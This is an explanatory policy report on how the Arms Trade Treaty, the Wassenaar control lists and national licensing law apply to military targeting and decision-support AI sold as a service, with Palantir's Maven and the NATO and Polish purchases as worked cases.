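# Arms transfer controls and military AI supplied as a service

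## Military AI as a service and the rules on arms transfers

Arms transfer controls are the laws and agreements states use to decide who may receive weapons and related parts, software and know-how from suppliers under their authority. A company that wants to sell a missile abroad normally needs a licence from its own government, which considers the buyer, the goods and the likely use. Most of these rules were developed for physical goods, which customs officers can inspect when they cross a border.

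Military AI fits this picture badly. An army can now send drone footage over a network to a computer in another country, where an AI model (a program trained on large amounts of data, in this case to recognise vehicles) sends back a list of possible targets. No weapon crosses a border, and the army may not even have a copy of the program, because the supplier sells it as software as a service, which customers use over a network on someone else's servers. Whether any government has to approve such a sale, and which one, depends on details that hardly mattered for tanks, such as where the model is hosted and who can switch it off.

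### What the systems take in and give out

Armies buy this kind of AI for three jobs, and a single product may do all of them. ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) analytics helps armies collect and interpret information about an adversary. It turns raw sensor data (drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals) into labelled detections, such as a box around a truck with a place and a time, or a count of the vehicles in a depot. Target recommendation combines those detections with what the army already knows about the enemy to produce a list of things to attack, often in order of priority. A decision-support system ranks, recommends or summarises options for a human commander. It also needs data about the army's own side, such as where its aircraft are and how much fuel they carry, and it returns a ranking of possible actions or a written answer to a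 question.

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines the three jobs. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it handles a target. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search live satellite or drone feeds for potential targets and draw a yellow box around each one. When the user selects a box, the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike the target, showing time to strike, distance and fuel for comparison. The user can order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Language models answer questions typed in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

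The ranking in that account covers strike assets, and a person picks the target. The separation is less clear than it sounds, because marking an object with a labeled box already suggests it as a target.

According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. CSIS also reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. These figures measure speed and headcount, not how many of the targets were the right ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) warn that poor or biased data can lead to unpredictable and harmful results, and that the opacity of AI models can hamper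 investigations into suspected violations of the laws of war.

### NATO's purchase of Maven

Maven is also exported. On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys technology for the alliance, finalised its purchase of a NATO edition for Allied Command Operations, the command responsible for NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists the system's functions as intelligence fusion and targeting, battlespace awareness and planning, and faster decision-making. The procurement took six months from the first outline of the requirement, and the agency expected the command to start using the system within 30 days of the announcement in April.

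NATO's military headquarters confirmed to the defence publisher Janes that the alliance had bought Palantir's Maven without a competition, and said that nine NATO countries were already using it (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the alliance had not disclosed the price.

By 22 June 2026 NATO's Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability, with security clearance for classified networks. The American colonel in charge of the programme described the arrangement as "NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centres" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). But Palantir's engineers provide the software and the system models, while NATO's own staff build applications on top, the colonel told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The platform supports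 AI models from several companies, including the French company Mistral and the American company Meta.

Some terms that NATO did not disclose are public for Poland's later contract. The Polish defence ministry signed it on 27 November 2026 for roughly $300 million. It runs for five years, starting only when the country's cyber command puts the system into service. According to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026), the ministry says that the data will stay on Polish military infrastructure and that the supplier will have neither access nor a way to shut the system down remotely.

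Palantir makes the same promise about Maven in general. In October, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reported that Louis Mosley, the company's head for the UK and Europe, had told Reuters that "there are no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could reach in and turn the system off. The ministry and the company both have an interest in that answer, and protesters in Poland had asked for an independent audit before the signing. Mosley's assurance also covers only a copy that is already running, not future updates, repairs or new models, all of which a supplier can withhold. Germany has stayed out. In April 2026 the head of its cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that the customer decides whether Palantir staff take part, and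 that any who do are cleared citizens of the country concerned.

### The delivery chain and a worked example

Military AI supplied as a service involves at least three parties. The software provider builds the system. The cloud provider owns the servers and rents out computing power and storage, as Microsoft has done for Israel's military. The user is the army that sends data and acts on the output.

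Often there is a fourth party, because the software provider may license the model from someone else. In the American version of Maven, Palantir integrates the system, while the AI company Anthropic has supplied the language model. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges defence vendors to remove its model from products they use in Pentagon work. CSIS quotes a senior Pentagon official who admitted that he could not easily switch to other models. The dispute involved no export, but it shows that a company two steps away from the soldiers can attach its own conditions, and that an army may struggle to replace it.

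NATO's edition can run a French model inside an American platform. The supplier state is the state with legal authority over the company or agency that provides a service, so more than one state may qualify.

In a simplified hosted version of military AI as a service, a company in state A has trained a model to find military vehicles and rank them as targets. It runs the model on servers in state B, rented from a cloud provider there. The army of state C uploads drone video and receives a ranked list of suggested targets, and its officers decide what to strike.

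In the installed version, the company copies the same model onto the army's own servers in state C, and the army may cut those servers off from outside networks. NATO's purchase, as the colonel describes it, is closest to this version. In the analyst version, the company's staff run the model on the video and send the army finished reports, much as a consultancy would, so the army never uses the model itself.

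The versions can produce the same list of targets from the same video. They differ in who holds what, including the logs of who used the system, when, and what it returned.

| | Hosted version | Installed version | Analyst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Company, on servers in B | Army of C has its own working copy | Company, on servers in B |
| **Data** | Army's uploads sit on the rented servers in B | Army of C | Company holds the video it receives; army gets reports |
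| **Logs** | Company and cloud provider | Army of C | Company |
| **Off switch** | Company or cloud provider | Army of C, unless the company built in an expiry date or kept a remote link | Company, which can stop sending reports |

Real contracts don't always fit neatly into these columns. Encryption can keep a cloud provider from reading what it stores, and an installed system may still send usage reports to its supplier. But the table shows a recurring conflict of interest. A government that wants to know how a foreign army uses the service, and to be able to end it, should prefer the hosted version, while an army that fears being cut off during a war should prefer the installed one. Armies had a new reason for that fear in October 2026, when Ukraine reported new restrictions on an American military satellite service it relied on. Mosley was trying to respond to this news.

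The installed version also looks most like an ordinary export, because a file ends up in another country and stays there. In the hosted version, only the army's own video and a list cross a border.

### Three sets of rules

The Arms Trade Treaty binds the states that have joined it. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013, and it entered into force on 24 December 2014. *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Varisco, Maletta and Robin, 2021) describes it as the first legally binding agreement to seek common international standards for the trade in conventional arms. It covers the export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering of eight categories of arms, and its scope articles determine how far, if at all, it applies to software. It prohibits some transfers and requires an exporting state to assess the risks of others before authorising them.

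As of late August 2026, the treaty had 118 parties and 25 states that had signed without ratifying, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on that month's conference. The United States is among the 25, but on 18 July 2019 it notified the UN that it does not intend to become a party. Under general treaty law, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join, so the notice ended that obligation for the United States. According to Solmirano's *Status of Participation* (2026), the parties include 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters and accounted for 43% of the global arms trade in 2021–2025, while states that signed without ratifying accounted for 48.5% and states that never signed for 8.5%. The underlying database tracks deliveries of major weapons, so these shares are a poor guide to who sells military software.

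The Wassenaar Arrangement is not binding, and each member government makes its own decision on each sale. It is one of four export control regimes that Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, describe as informal groups of states that agree on guidelines. It began in 1996 as the successor to the Western allies' Cold War export control committee. Its main products are the Munitions List, which has 22 categories of items designed for military use, and a longer list of dual-use goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Members update both lists every year, and non-members may also adopt them, as the head of the secretariat reminded the treaty's conference (Molnár, *General Debate Statement*, 2026). Members also report to one another twice a year on what they have sold or refused to sell to non-members (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation,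 *Fact Sheet*, 2023).

The memberships of the Arms Trade Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement differ. The table combines the treaty's *Treaty Status* list with the 42 members named in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The Arrangement still had 42 members in August 2026, with its next annual meeting due in December.

| Supplier | Arms Trade Treaty | Wassenaar Arrangement |
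|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, will not join | Member |
| France, Germany, Italy, UK, South Korea | Party | Member |
| China | Party | Outside |
| Russia, India | Never signed | Member |
| Türkiye | Signed only | Member |
| Israel, United Arab Emirates | Signed only | Outside |

National licensing law is the only one of these that binds a company directly. The treaty obliges its parties to run a national control system, and Wassenaar members write the common lists into their own law, but a firm that exports without permission breaks a particular country's law and faces that country's penalties. In the United States, the State Department licenses military items and "defence services", which means helping a foreign person with military equipment or activities. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items. The European Union's dual-use regulation applies directly to companies, although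 national authorities issue the licences. Arms exports remain a matter for each member state's own law, under criteria the members have agreed in common. The United Kingdom runs a separate system, and China, Israel and Russia also have export control laws, so every supplier in the table has rules of this kind.

The treaty therefore puts no duty on the United States when Maven is sold to NATO or Poland, and only American licensing law controls the export. In the worked example, control depends almost entirely on state A, though state B may also claim jurisdiction because the servers are on its territory. Governments disagree about whether remote use counts as an export. If A's law does not count it, the company may be able to offer the hosted version without any government's permission.

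### The questions a control system has to answer

A licensing official in state A who learned of the company's plans would have to work through these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Do the rules cover the thing at all? The treaty's categories and the control lists may take in the drone that films the vehicles and leave out the model that ranks them.
2. Does a transfer happen? In the installed version a copy of the model moves. In the hosted version the army only gains the use of it, and in the analyst version it receives help from people.
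3. How likely is it that the army of C will use the results unlawfully, and what can the official find out about that before the service starts?
4. Who checks the use afterwards, and from whose logs?
5. How does supply end? Revocation can mean that A withdraws the licence, or that the company withdraws the technical means to go on using the service. In the installed version A can do the former and the army's copy will keep running.
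6. If the army strikes a bus because the list had it down as a troop carrier, who answers for that besides the army?

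## What the Arms Trade Treaty covers

Articles 2 to 5 of the Arms Trade Treaty set its scope, and none of them mentions software, technology or services. In the text that the United Nations published as *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), the word "technology" appears only in the preamble, where the parties acknowledge that controls should not hamper legitimate trade in technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty therefore covers a targeting service only if its articles on weapons and their parts can be interpreted to include one.

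### The scope articles

Article 2(1) lists eight categories of conventional arms: tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. The first seven come from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, set up in 1991, through which governments report their imports and exports of heavy weapons. The register had a different purpose from the treaty. Lustgarten (2015), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, explains that the register's main aim was publicity, because governments hoped to prevent secret build-ups of heavy weapons after the first Gulf War. The register's categories therefore describe large, countable objects.

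Article 2(2) defines "transfer" as export, import, transit, trans-shipment (unloading goods on the way and reloading them onto other transport) and brokering. It does not define the five activities, so a government has some freedom to treat an electronic delivery as an export. But these activities count only as part of the trade in conventional arms, so even under a broad reading of "export", what is sent abroad must still qualify as conventional arms.

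Article 2(3) exempts a party that moves its own arms across a border for its own use and keeps ownership of them, as when it sends tanks abroad with its troops. Lustgarten points out that a state can't use this exemption to lend weapons to an ally, because the ally would be the one using them. If a loan of tanks counts as a transfer, a company that hosts a model and never gives it up can't escape the treaty just by keeping ownership. Whether the treaty applies then depends on whether a model is the kind of item it covers.

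Article 3 covers the ammunition that the listed weapons fire, launch or deliver. Article 4 covers parts and components, but only when they are exported "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of those weapons. Parties must control exports of both and apply the treaty's prohibitions and risk assessment to them. The articles on brokering, transit and diversion (arms ending up with someone other than the agreed recipient) cover only the eight categories of listed weapons. So even if an AI model counted as a component, the treaty would not require a party to regulate the middleman who arranged the sale.

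Article 5 requires each party to run a national control system with a control list, and to send the list to the treaty's secretariat. Article 5(3) encourages parties to apply the treaty to "the broadest range of conventional arms". For the seven heavy categories, national definitions must cover at least what the UN register's descriptions covered when the treaty entered into force in December 2014. Later improvements to the register don't raise that minimum.

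A July 2012 United Nations draft applied the treaty to the listed categories "at a minimum". According to Lustgarten, the phrase caused confusion and controversy, and negotiators dropped it. Article 5(3) of the final text encourages states to apply the treaty beyond those categories, but does not oblige them to.

### Whether a targeting service could count anyway

The best argument for coverage starts from the fact that the treaty doesn't define "parts and components". Lawyers give an undefined treaty term its ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose, which here includes reducing human suffering. An importer who received every physical part of a guided missile but not its guidance software could not assemble a working missile, so the software belongs among the parts. The same reasoning seems to extend to the targeting model. An artillery shell lands in the same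 place whether the crew gets its aim point from a computer bolted to the gun or from a server a thousand kilometres away, so if the computer is a component, the server arguably is too.

The argument holds for guidance software but fails for software run on a server, because Article 4 applies only if the export lets the recipient "assemble" a listed weapon. Helping the recipient use a weapon it already has is not enough. In the worked example, C's army owns finished artillery before it signs up for the service, and would still own the artillery if the company cancelled.

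The installed version comes closest to being covered, because a copy of the model reaches C and stays there, as a spare part would. But that copy runs on a headquarters server and only finds and ranks vehicles. If the company loaded the same file into a missile so that the missile could recognise its own targets, the file would be part of a listed weapon, and a party would have to control it along with the rest of the missile.

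In the hosted version, C's army receives only a list, which cannot be built into a weapon. The case for applying the treaty is even weaker in the analyst version, because a finished report is advice, and the treaty has no rule on military advice.

A party could also widen its controls through national definitions. It is free to decide that an "artillery system" includes the software that directs it, wherever the software runs. Some parties already use lists that go well beyond the treaty. The Philippines told other parties in *Challenges Related to the Scope of the Treaty* (2026) that it updates its military list in line with the European Union's, and that its controls extend to brokering and "other transfer-related services". In context, that phrase seems to mean services along the delivery chain, not a service that is itself the product. Still, the example shows how a party could choose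 to cover all three versions, though its choice would not bind any other party.

Governments' disagreements over the UN register also count against the idea that the existing categories include targeting services. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), prepared for the treaty's twelfth annual conference, summarises what the United Kingdom said in March 2026 about the register's latest expert group. By the UK's account, the experts agreed that the categories cover unmanned systems that meet the definitions, but remained divided over enabling systems, such as refuelling and mine-laying platforms. If governments can't agree to include aircraft that refuel bombers, it is hard to argue that they have already agreed to include servers that suggest targets.

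### What the silence permits

The preamble leaves states free to adopt stricter measures, so a party may require a licence for all three versions, though it may also require none. A party that lets its companies sell the hosted version to any army doesn't breach the treaty, even if it knows that the army will use the results to attack civilians. Article 6 prohibits authorising transfers with such knowledge, but it covers only the listed arms, their ammunition and their parts. Other international law may still make the supplier state responsible. The annual reports that parties must file cover only the eight categories, so other governments wouldn't learn of the sale from them.

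The treaty can apply indirectly to a service when a supplier sells it together with a weapon. A party assessing an export of armed drones must consider relevant factors, and a targeting subscription sold with the drones is plausibly one of them. Selling only the subscription to an army that already has drones would not trigger an assessment.

### The 2026 debate

In *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement to the working group's March meeting, the campaign coalition Control Arms warned that technological advances were increasingly overtaking the treaty's scope. It said that autonomous weapons, directed-energy weapons and some uncrewed systems might fall outside the treaty, depending on how each state reads the categories. It also listed much older gaps, including grenades, military explosives and mortars under 75 mm. These examples are all weapons or explosives, and the statement did not mention software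 that advises a commander.

Some delegations at the same meeting raised artificial intelligence and the blurring of civilian and military technology. Others replied that for many states the pressing problems were still small arms, parts and components. The chair, Colonel Philippe Lejeune of France, acknowledged the remarks about dual-use technology and reminded delegates that the treaty "applies to conventional arms". Delegates also discussed an informal group of experts that would review national control lists and draft recommendations. Several supported it, while others worried about duplicated work and an overloaded agenda. Lejeune postponed the question until the next meeting.

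In a briefing for the August conference, Control Arms (2026) wrote that only 53 parties, or 45%, regulate parts and components, although Article 4 requires all parties to do so. Most of the 53 belong to the European Union or the Wassenaar Arrangement. Control Arms, a campaign group, did not explain in the briefing how it counted. The working group's discussions also suggest that regulation is incomplete, since many parties have yet to adopt a comprehensive control list. Delegates noted that these states may still control some items through firearms or explosives laws.

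The conference of 24–28 August 2026 adopted the working group's recommendation on scope almost unchanged. It asked the group to continue its discussions and to keep considering whether an informal group would be useful. Control Arms had urged governments to move on to concrete mechanisms, but they did not create any. None of the decisions in the ATT Secretariat's final report mentions AI or software. The report does not record speeches, so a delegate may have raised either subject from the floor.

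One government, the Republic of the Philippines, did address software in writing. In *Proposed Language on Drones, Autonomous Drones, and Emerging Technologies* (2026), it asked the conference to encourage parties to exchange national practices on transfers of drones, components and "enabling software and technologies". It also proposed a sentence saying that such discussion should not, by itself, expand the treaty's categories. The conference adopted neither passage, though the final report lists the paper in its annex.

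The parties are also writing a five-year strategy, which the United Kingdom proposed and the 2025 conference endorsed. They are due to consider it for adoption at the next conference, in Geneva on 23–27 August 2027. The ATT Extended Bureau's *Proposed Draft Elements for a Five-Year Strategy for the ATT* (2026) rules out creating new legal obligations or trying to amend the treaty. Its possible topics include national control lists, but scope is not one of its seven themes. The peacebuilding organisation Saferworld complained in *Follow-up after informal ATT strategy consultation* (2026) that an earlier version of the draft read like a broad list of possibilities without clear priorities.

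### Widening the scope or leaving it alone

The main argument for widening the treaty is that it binds its parties, which include China. Wassenaar's lists cover some software, but they are not binding and China is not a member. Of the two, only the treaty could let other governments hold China to a common rule on targeting services. Without such a rule, one party can refuse a sale that another approves, and both will have complied with the treaty.

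American negotiators resisted full coverage of ammunition, stressing how hard it is to monitor cartridges after export. That objection is much weaker for a hosted model, because the supplier has logs of its use, but it still applies to a version installed on the customer's own systems.

However, a rule on hosted models would add work for national licensing offices, and more than half the parties apparently don't yet control tank parts. The treaty is also short of money, and the August conference warned that unpaid contributions put future meetings at risk. A wider scope also wouldn't affect Maven, because the United States has said it won't join the treaty.

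Drafting a category would also be difficult. Traffic planners and artillery officers can both use a service that finds vehicles in satellite images, so a category broad enough to cover military uses could easily include ordinary commercial software. Wassenaar's members can correct a badly drafted entry at their yearly revision, but parties to the treaty would have to wait years.

These are strong reasons not to start with an amendment, but weaker reasons not to agree on what the existing words mean, which the treaty already lists among the conference's tasks. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, proposed a regular platform for exchanging views on scope. *Reviewing the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the conference must review "developments in the field of conventional arms" but currently has no mechanism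 for doing so. It suggests an expert group or a review conference, neither of which needs an amendment. Parties could use either one to agree that software inside a listed weapon is a component. It seems hard to read "assemble" broadly enough to cover the hosted version, so covering that would take new text.

### How an amendment would work

Article 20 allowed parties to propose amendments starting six years after the treaty entered into force. The 2021 conference was the first that could consider any, and according to SIPRI no party proposed one. The conference may now consider amendments only every three years. If the count runs from 2021, the next opportunity is August 2027.

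A party must submit its proposed amendment in writing, and the secretariat must circulate it at least 180 days before the conference, or by 24 February for the 2027 conference. The conference considers the proposal only if a majority of the parties (currently at least 60) declare their support for doing so within 120 days of circulation. Parties must then make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a three-quarters majority of those present and voting can adopt the amendment. If all 91 parties at the August 2026 conference had voted, adoption would have required 69 votes.

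An adopted amendment enters into force 90 days after a majority of the parties have formally accepted it, and only for the states that have done so. A supplier state that did not accept an amendment covering targeting services could go on applying the 2013 text, whether or not it had voted against the change.

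## Which software and models are on the control lists

Unlike the Arms Trade Treaty, the Wassenaar lists name software, but their military software entries don't mention AI. A company that has trained a targeting model must fit it into categories that officials wrote with fire-control computers and command posts in mind. The company classifies its own product first, and applies for a licence only if it thinks it needs one. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI points out in a 2026 paper on AI and export controls that some companies and researchers may not know they are exporters.

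### The entries most likely to apply

Most entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) describe equipment, and the last two cover software (ML21) and technology (ML22). Software means programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can run. Technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a design, a manual or a consultant's training course. Much of ML21 and nearly all of ML22 refer back to other entries, so anyone classifying software usually has to check first whether the equipment it is for is listed.

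| Entry | What it covers | What it could reach in a targeting service |
|---|---|---|
| **ML5.b** | Military equipment for acquiring or tracking targets, recognising objects and fusing sensor data | A purpose-built terminal with the model inside |
| **ML11.a** | Military electronics, including automated command and control systems | A headquarters system that displays the battle and helps allocate forces |
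| **ML21.a** | Software for developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed equipment or listed software | The terminal's software, or a tool built to train the targeting model |
| **ML21.b.4** | Military software for command, communications, control and intelligence | A platform like Maven |
| **ML21.c** | Software that lets unlisted equipment do the military job of listed equipment | The model on an ordinary server |
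| **ML22.a** | Technology required to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed items | Training data, or a model sent without the code that runs it |

ML21.c best fits the installed version of the worked example. The army's servers may be ordinary commercial machines, but the model enables them to recognise targets, which is a function of ML5 equipment. A note to ML21.c refers anyone classifying a general-purpose computer with such software installed to the equipment entries, so a server with the model installed can itself count as military equipment.

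Two other paragraphs could cover features of a decision-support system. ML21.b.2 covers military software that simulates operational scenarios, which a system would do if it played out several courses of action. ML21.b.3 covers software for determining the effects of weapons, and is the only paragraph of ML21 that applies regardless of what the software was designed or modified to do. A function that estimates the blast damage from each proposed strike could fall under it even if the developer wrote it for an insurance company.

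These entries change slowly. The arrangement published its latest lists on 5 December 2025 (University of Liège, *Chaudfontaine Newsletter Issue 61*, 2025), and the chair's summary of that year's changes doesn't mention software. Ireland's military list of May 2026 repeats ML5, ML21 and ML22 almost word for word (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Control of Exports (National Military Export Control List) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*).

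Ireland's wording follows the Council of the European Union's *Common Military List of the European Union* (2025). The EU list keeps Wassenaar's numbering and lists the equipment covered by the members' common criteria on arms exports. Ministers had the list on their agenda again on 23 February 2026 (Council of the European Union, *List of 'A' Items*, 2026). Britain has a separate military list, headed "Military goods, software and technology" in the UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025).

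The US Munitions List has its own numbering, with military electronics in Category XI and fire control in Category XII, and a different standard for inclusion. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a revision that took effect that September, describes the list as comprising items that give a "critical military or intelligence advantage", along with weapons that have an inherently military function. Under this standard, the department kept large underwater drones on the list because they could carry torpedoes or naval mines, although commenters objected that oceanographers and the oil industry use some of the models. When an entry describes an item by its features, the item is controlled even if it has civilian uses.

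### "Specially designed", "required" and "in the public domain"

Most software cases depend on the phrase "specially designed or modified", which the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't define. The list puts defined terms in quotation marks, and all other words, including "specially designed", keep their dictionary meaning. SIPRI reports that states interpret the phrase differently, so some control more than others. Officials might disagree, for example, on whether to judge software by what it can do or by what its developer intended to make.

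American law defines "specially designed" to exclude, among other things, software that the developer knowingly made for use with both listed military items and unlisted products, provided that documents from the time of development prove it.

The word "modified" matters for AI because developers often fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on new examples. ML21.a and ML21.c cover modified software. ML21.b.4, on command software, covers only "specially designed" software, so a lightly adapted civilian product may fall outside it. ML17, which covers miscellaneous equipment, defines a modification as any change that gives a civilian item military capabilities equivalent to those of a purpose-built military item. That definition applies only within ML17, but it seems a sensible guide to fine-tuning.

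The lists control technology only if it is "required", which covers only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance or function. General knowledge of neural networks fails this test because it is as useful for building a model that spots crop disease as for building a targeting model. Technology that meets the test stays controlled even if it would also work in an unlisted product. A mixed civilian and military purpose can therefore keep software off the list, but not technology.

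ML22 exempts information "in the public domain", meaning that its owner has made it available without restricting who may pass it on. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction. SIPRI describes public-domain software as generally exempt too, which matches the rules for the dual-use list. But on the munitions list, the exemption appears in ML22, which covers technology, and not in ML21, which covers software. If a company posts a military targeting model on the open internet, the model's status may depend on whether it counts as software or as technology.

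A trained model could count as either software or technical data, and SIPRI accepts both readings. The model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Numbers aren't instructions, so a weights file by itself looks more like technical data, which the list illustrates with "models, formulae, tables" (though the drafters probably had engineering models in mind). But when the file is combined with the code that runs it, it is hard to distinguish from any other program that contains data.

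### Four items classified

A model trained to recognise targets for one army is very probably on the list. The developer chose its categories (tank, howitzer, troop carrier) for a military customer and trained it on that customer's footage, which should satisfy "specially designed" on almost any reading. ML21.c covers the model on an ordinary server, and ML21.a covers it inside a purpose-built terminal. If the company sends only the weights, to an army that already has the code to run them, ML22 fits better, because the weights are the part responsible for recognising a howitzer. SIPRI reports that many arms producers collect and label their own training data or commission a proprietary set, which makes the military purpose easier to establish. The model's status is the same in all three versions of the worked example, but whether using it remotely counts as exporting it is a separate question.

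A general language model that staff officers use for planning is very probably not on the control lists, because its developer built it for general use. The planning application around it is more likely to be listed, because Wassenaar's definition of an automated command and control system includes displaying the situation, calculating how to allocate forces and preparing data for decisions, which is close to what a decision-support system does. On a platform like NATO's, the American application probably needs a licence, though the French language model inside it may not.

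Fine-tuning could change that. If the developer trains the model further on military doctrine and past operation orders until it can do the work of a command system, it has arguably modified the software in the sense of ML21.c. But if an army with the skill to do the same training downloads the general model and trains it on its own servers, the developer has exported only the uncontrolled general model, even though the army ends up with a controlled capability.

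The United States briefly tried to control AI models regardless of their purpose. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, identified by the amount of computation used to train them. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, it said it would rescind the rule.

A labelled training set contains no instructions, so it isn't software, but it may be technology. SIPRI works through the stages of building a model to find where the "required" test starts to apply. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet it, even when the finished model is on the list. Raw data does little by itself, but selecting, cleaning and labelling it fits it to a particular purpose. For example, a set of drone images in which analysts have marked every type of enemy missile launcher has few uses besides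 teaching a model to find launchers, so ML22 would cover it as technology for developing listed software.

ML17.f may also apply. It covers military "libraries", meaning collections of technical information that can improve a system's performance when consulted. This definition fits a file of radar signatures that an aircraft looks up in flight, but it fits a training set less well because the finished model does not refer back to the training data.

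Governments are most likely to disagree about analytics tools sold to both civilians and armies. Suppose a company sells traffic planners, retailers and military intelligence staff software that finds vehicles in satellite images. The developer didn't specially design it for military use, so ML5 and ML21 don't cover it. If the company makes an edition that tells tanks from lorries and ranks them by threat, it has modified the software for military use, and that edition probably belongs under ML21.c while the original stays off the list. The company might avoid this control by selling the army the civilian edition with a function that lets users add their own categories. SIPRI concedes that controls can't cover every widely applicable model or data set without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

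### Catch-all controls

Governments can still require a licence for an unlisted item because of where it is going or what the buyer will do with it. According to SIPRI, these catch-all controls apply to unlisted software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. The EU's dual-use regulation also applies the military end-use control to countries under the EU's own arms embargoes.

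In the worked example, if state C is under no embargo, the catch-all control on military use doesn't apply, even if the company supplies C's army with a civilian analytics tool knowing that the army will pick targets with it. In the EU, the control may not apply even under an embargo, because "military end use" essentially means putting the item into listed military equipment, or using it to develop, make or maintain such equipment. That definition doesn't cover an intelligence officer running commercial software on an office computer. Britain adopted a broader rule in 2022 that can cover any use by the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country once the government has notified the exporter.

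The US Commerce Department can also impose licence requirements without first changing the public list. It does this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular product, buyer or destination.

SIPRI proposes extending military end-use controls to certain high-risk countries and buyers, including those that might use AI models in systematic and grave violations of human rights or the laws of war. The EU already has a similar rule for unlisted cyber-surveillance tools, but it concerns covert monitoring of people through information and telecommunications systems, so it would not normally cover the analysis of drone footage. SIPRI's proposal would be harder to apply than an embargo, which any exporter can look up, because judging how an army behaves is more difficult and more open to dispute. A government could make that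 judgement itself and publish the names of the countries and units concerned.

Any of these rules would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can't see a model leave the country as a file, and SIPRI says authorities have to rely on investigative methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics.

### The American control on imagery software

A government can also list software by its technical features, whoever buys it. On 6 January 2020, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export one kind of geospatial software to any destination except Canada, with a narrow exception for the US government. The rule covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of measured points that map a surface).

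The rule and *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*, Berkeley Lab's notice to its researchers, set out the technical conditions for control. The software had to let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface. It then had to standardise the scale, colour and rotation of those examples, train the network on them, and find further objects by matching their rotational pattern.

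So the control applied to a tool for making models, and not to a finished model or its results. In the worked example, it would have applied if the company had given C's army such a tool for teaching the model new types of vehicle, but not if the company had shipped the trained model or sent back a list of targets. A developer could also have avoided the control by leaving out the rotation step. The narrow wording protected ordinary software but made the control easy to avoid. Civilian companies still had reason to pay attention, and the law firm Procopio headlined its note to clients *U.S. Commerce Department Bans Export of Certain Self-Driving Vehicle Software*, although the rule required licences and did not ban exports outright.

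BIS had put the software into a holding category for items that the government wants to control but that have no permanent entry yet. An item in that category drops back to the least restricted class after a year unless BIS extends the control or writes a permanent entry. BIS extended the control in January 2021 and then for another year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). American rules allow those two extensions only if the government has proposed the control to the relevant multilateral regime, so it had presumably done so.

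It is unclear whether Wassenaar's members ever adopted the control. ML21 in the December 2022 edition has nothing like it, though a tool with so many civilian uses would more naturally go on the dual-use list. It is also unclear whether BIS renewed the control after January 2023, so an exporter would have to check the current American list to see whether a licence is still needed.

### Consensus, Russia and controls outside the arrangement

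Wassenaar's members decide by consensus at their annual plenary, so any member can block a new entry (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Wassenaar Arrangement*). Russia has held this veto throughout its full-scale war against Ukraine, while its opponents have used the lists to keep military technology away from it. The European Commission (2025) wrote that the regimes made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult.

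The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions for less sensitive items. At its plenary of 3–4 December 2025, it updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. It also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems that members thought no longer had military significance. Members would find it harder to agree on a new entry for battlefield AI while some of them are on opposite sides of a war.

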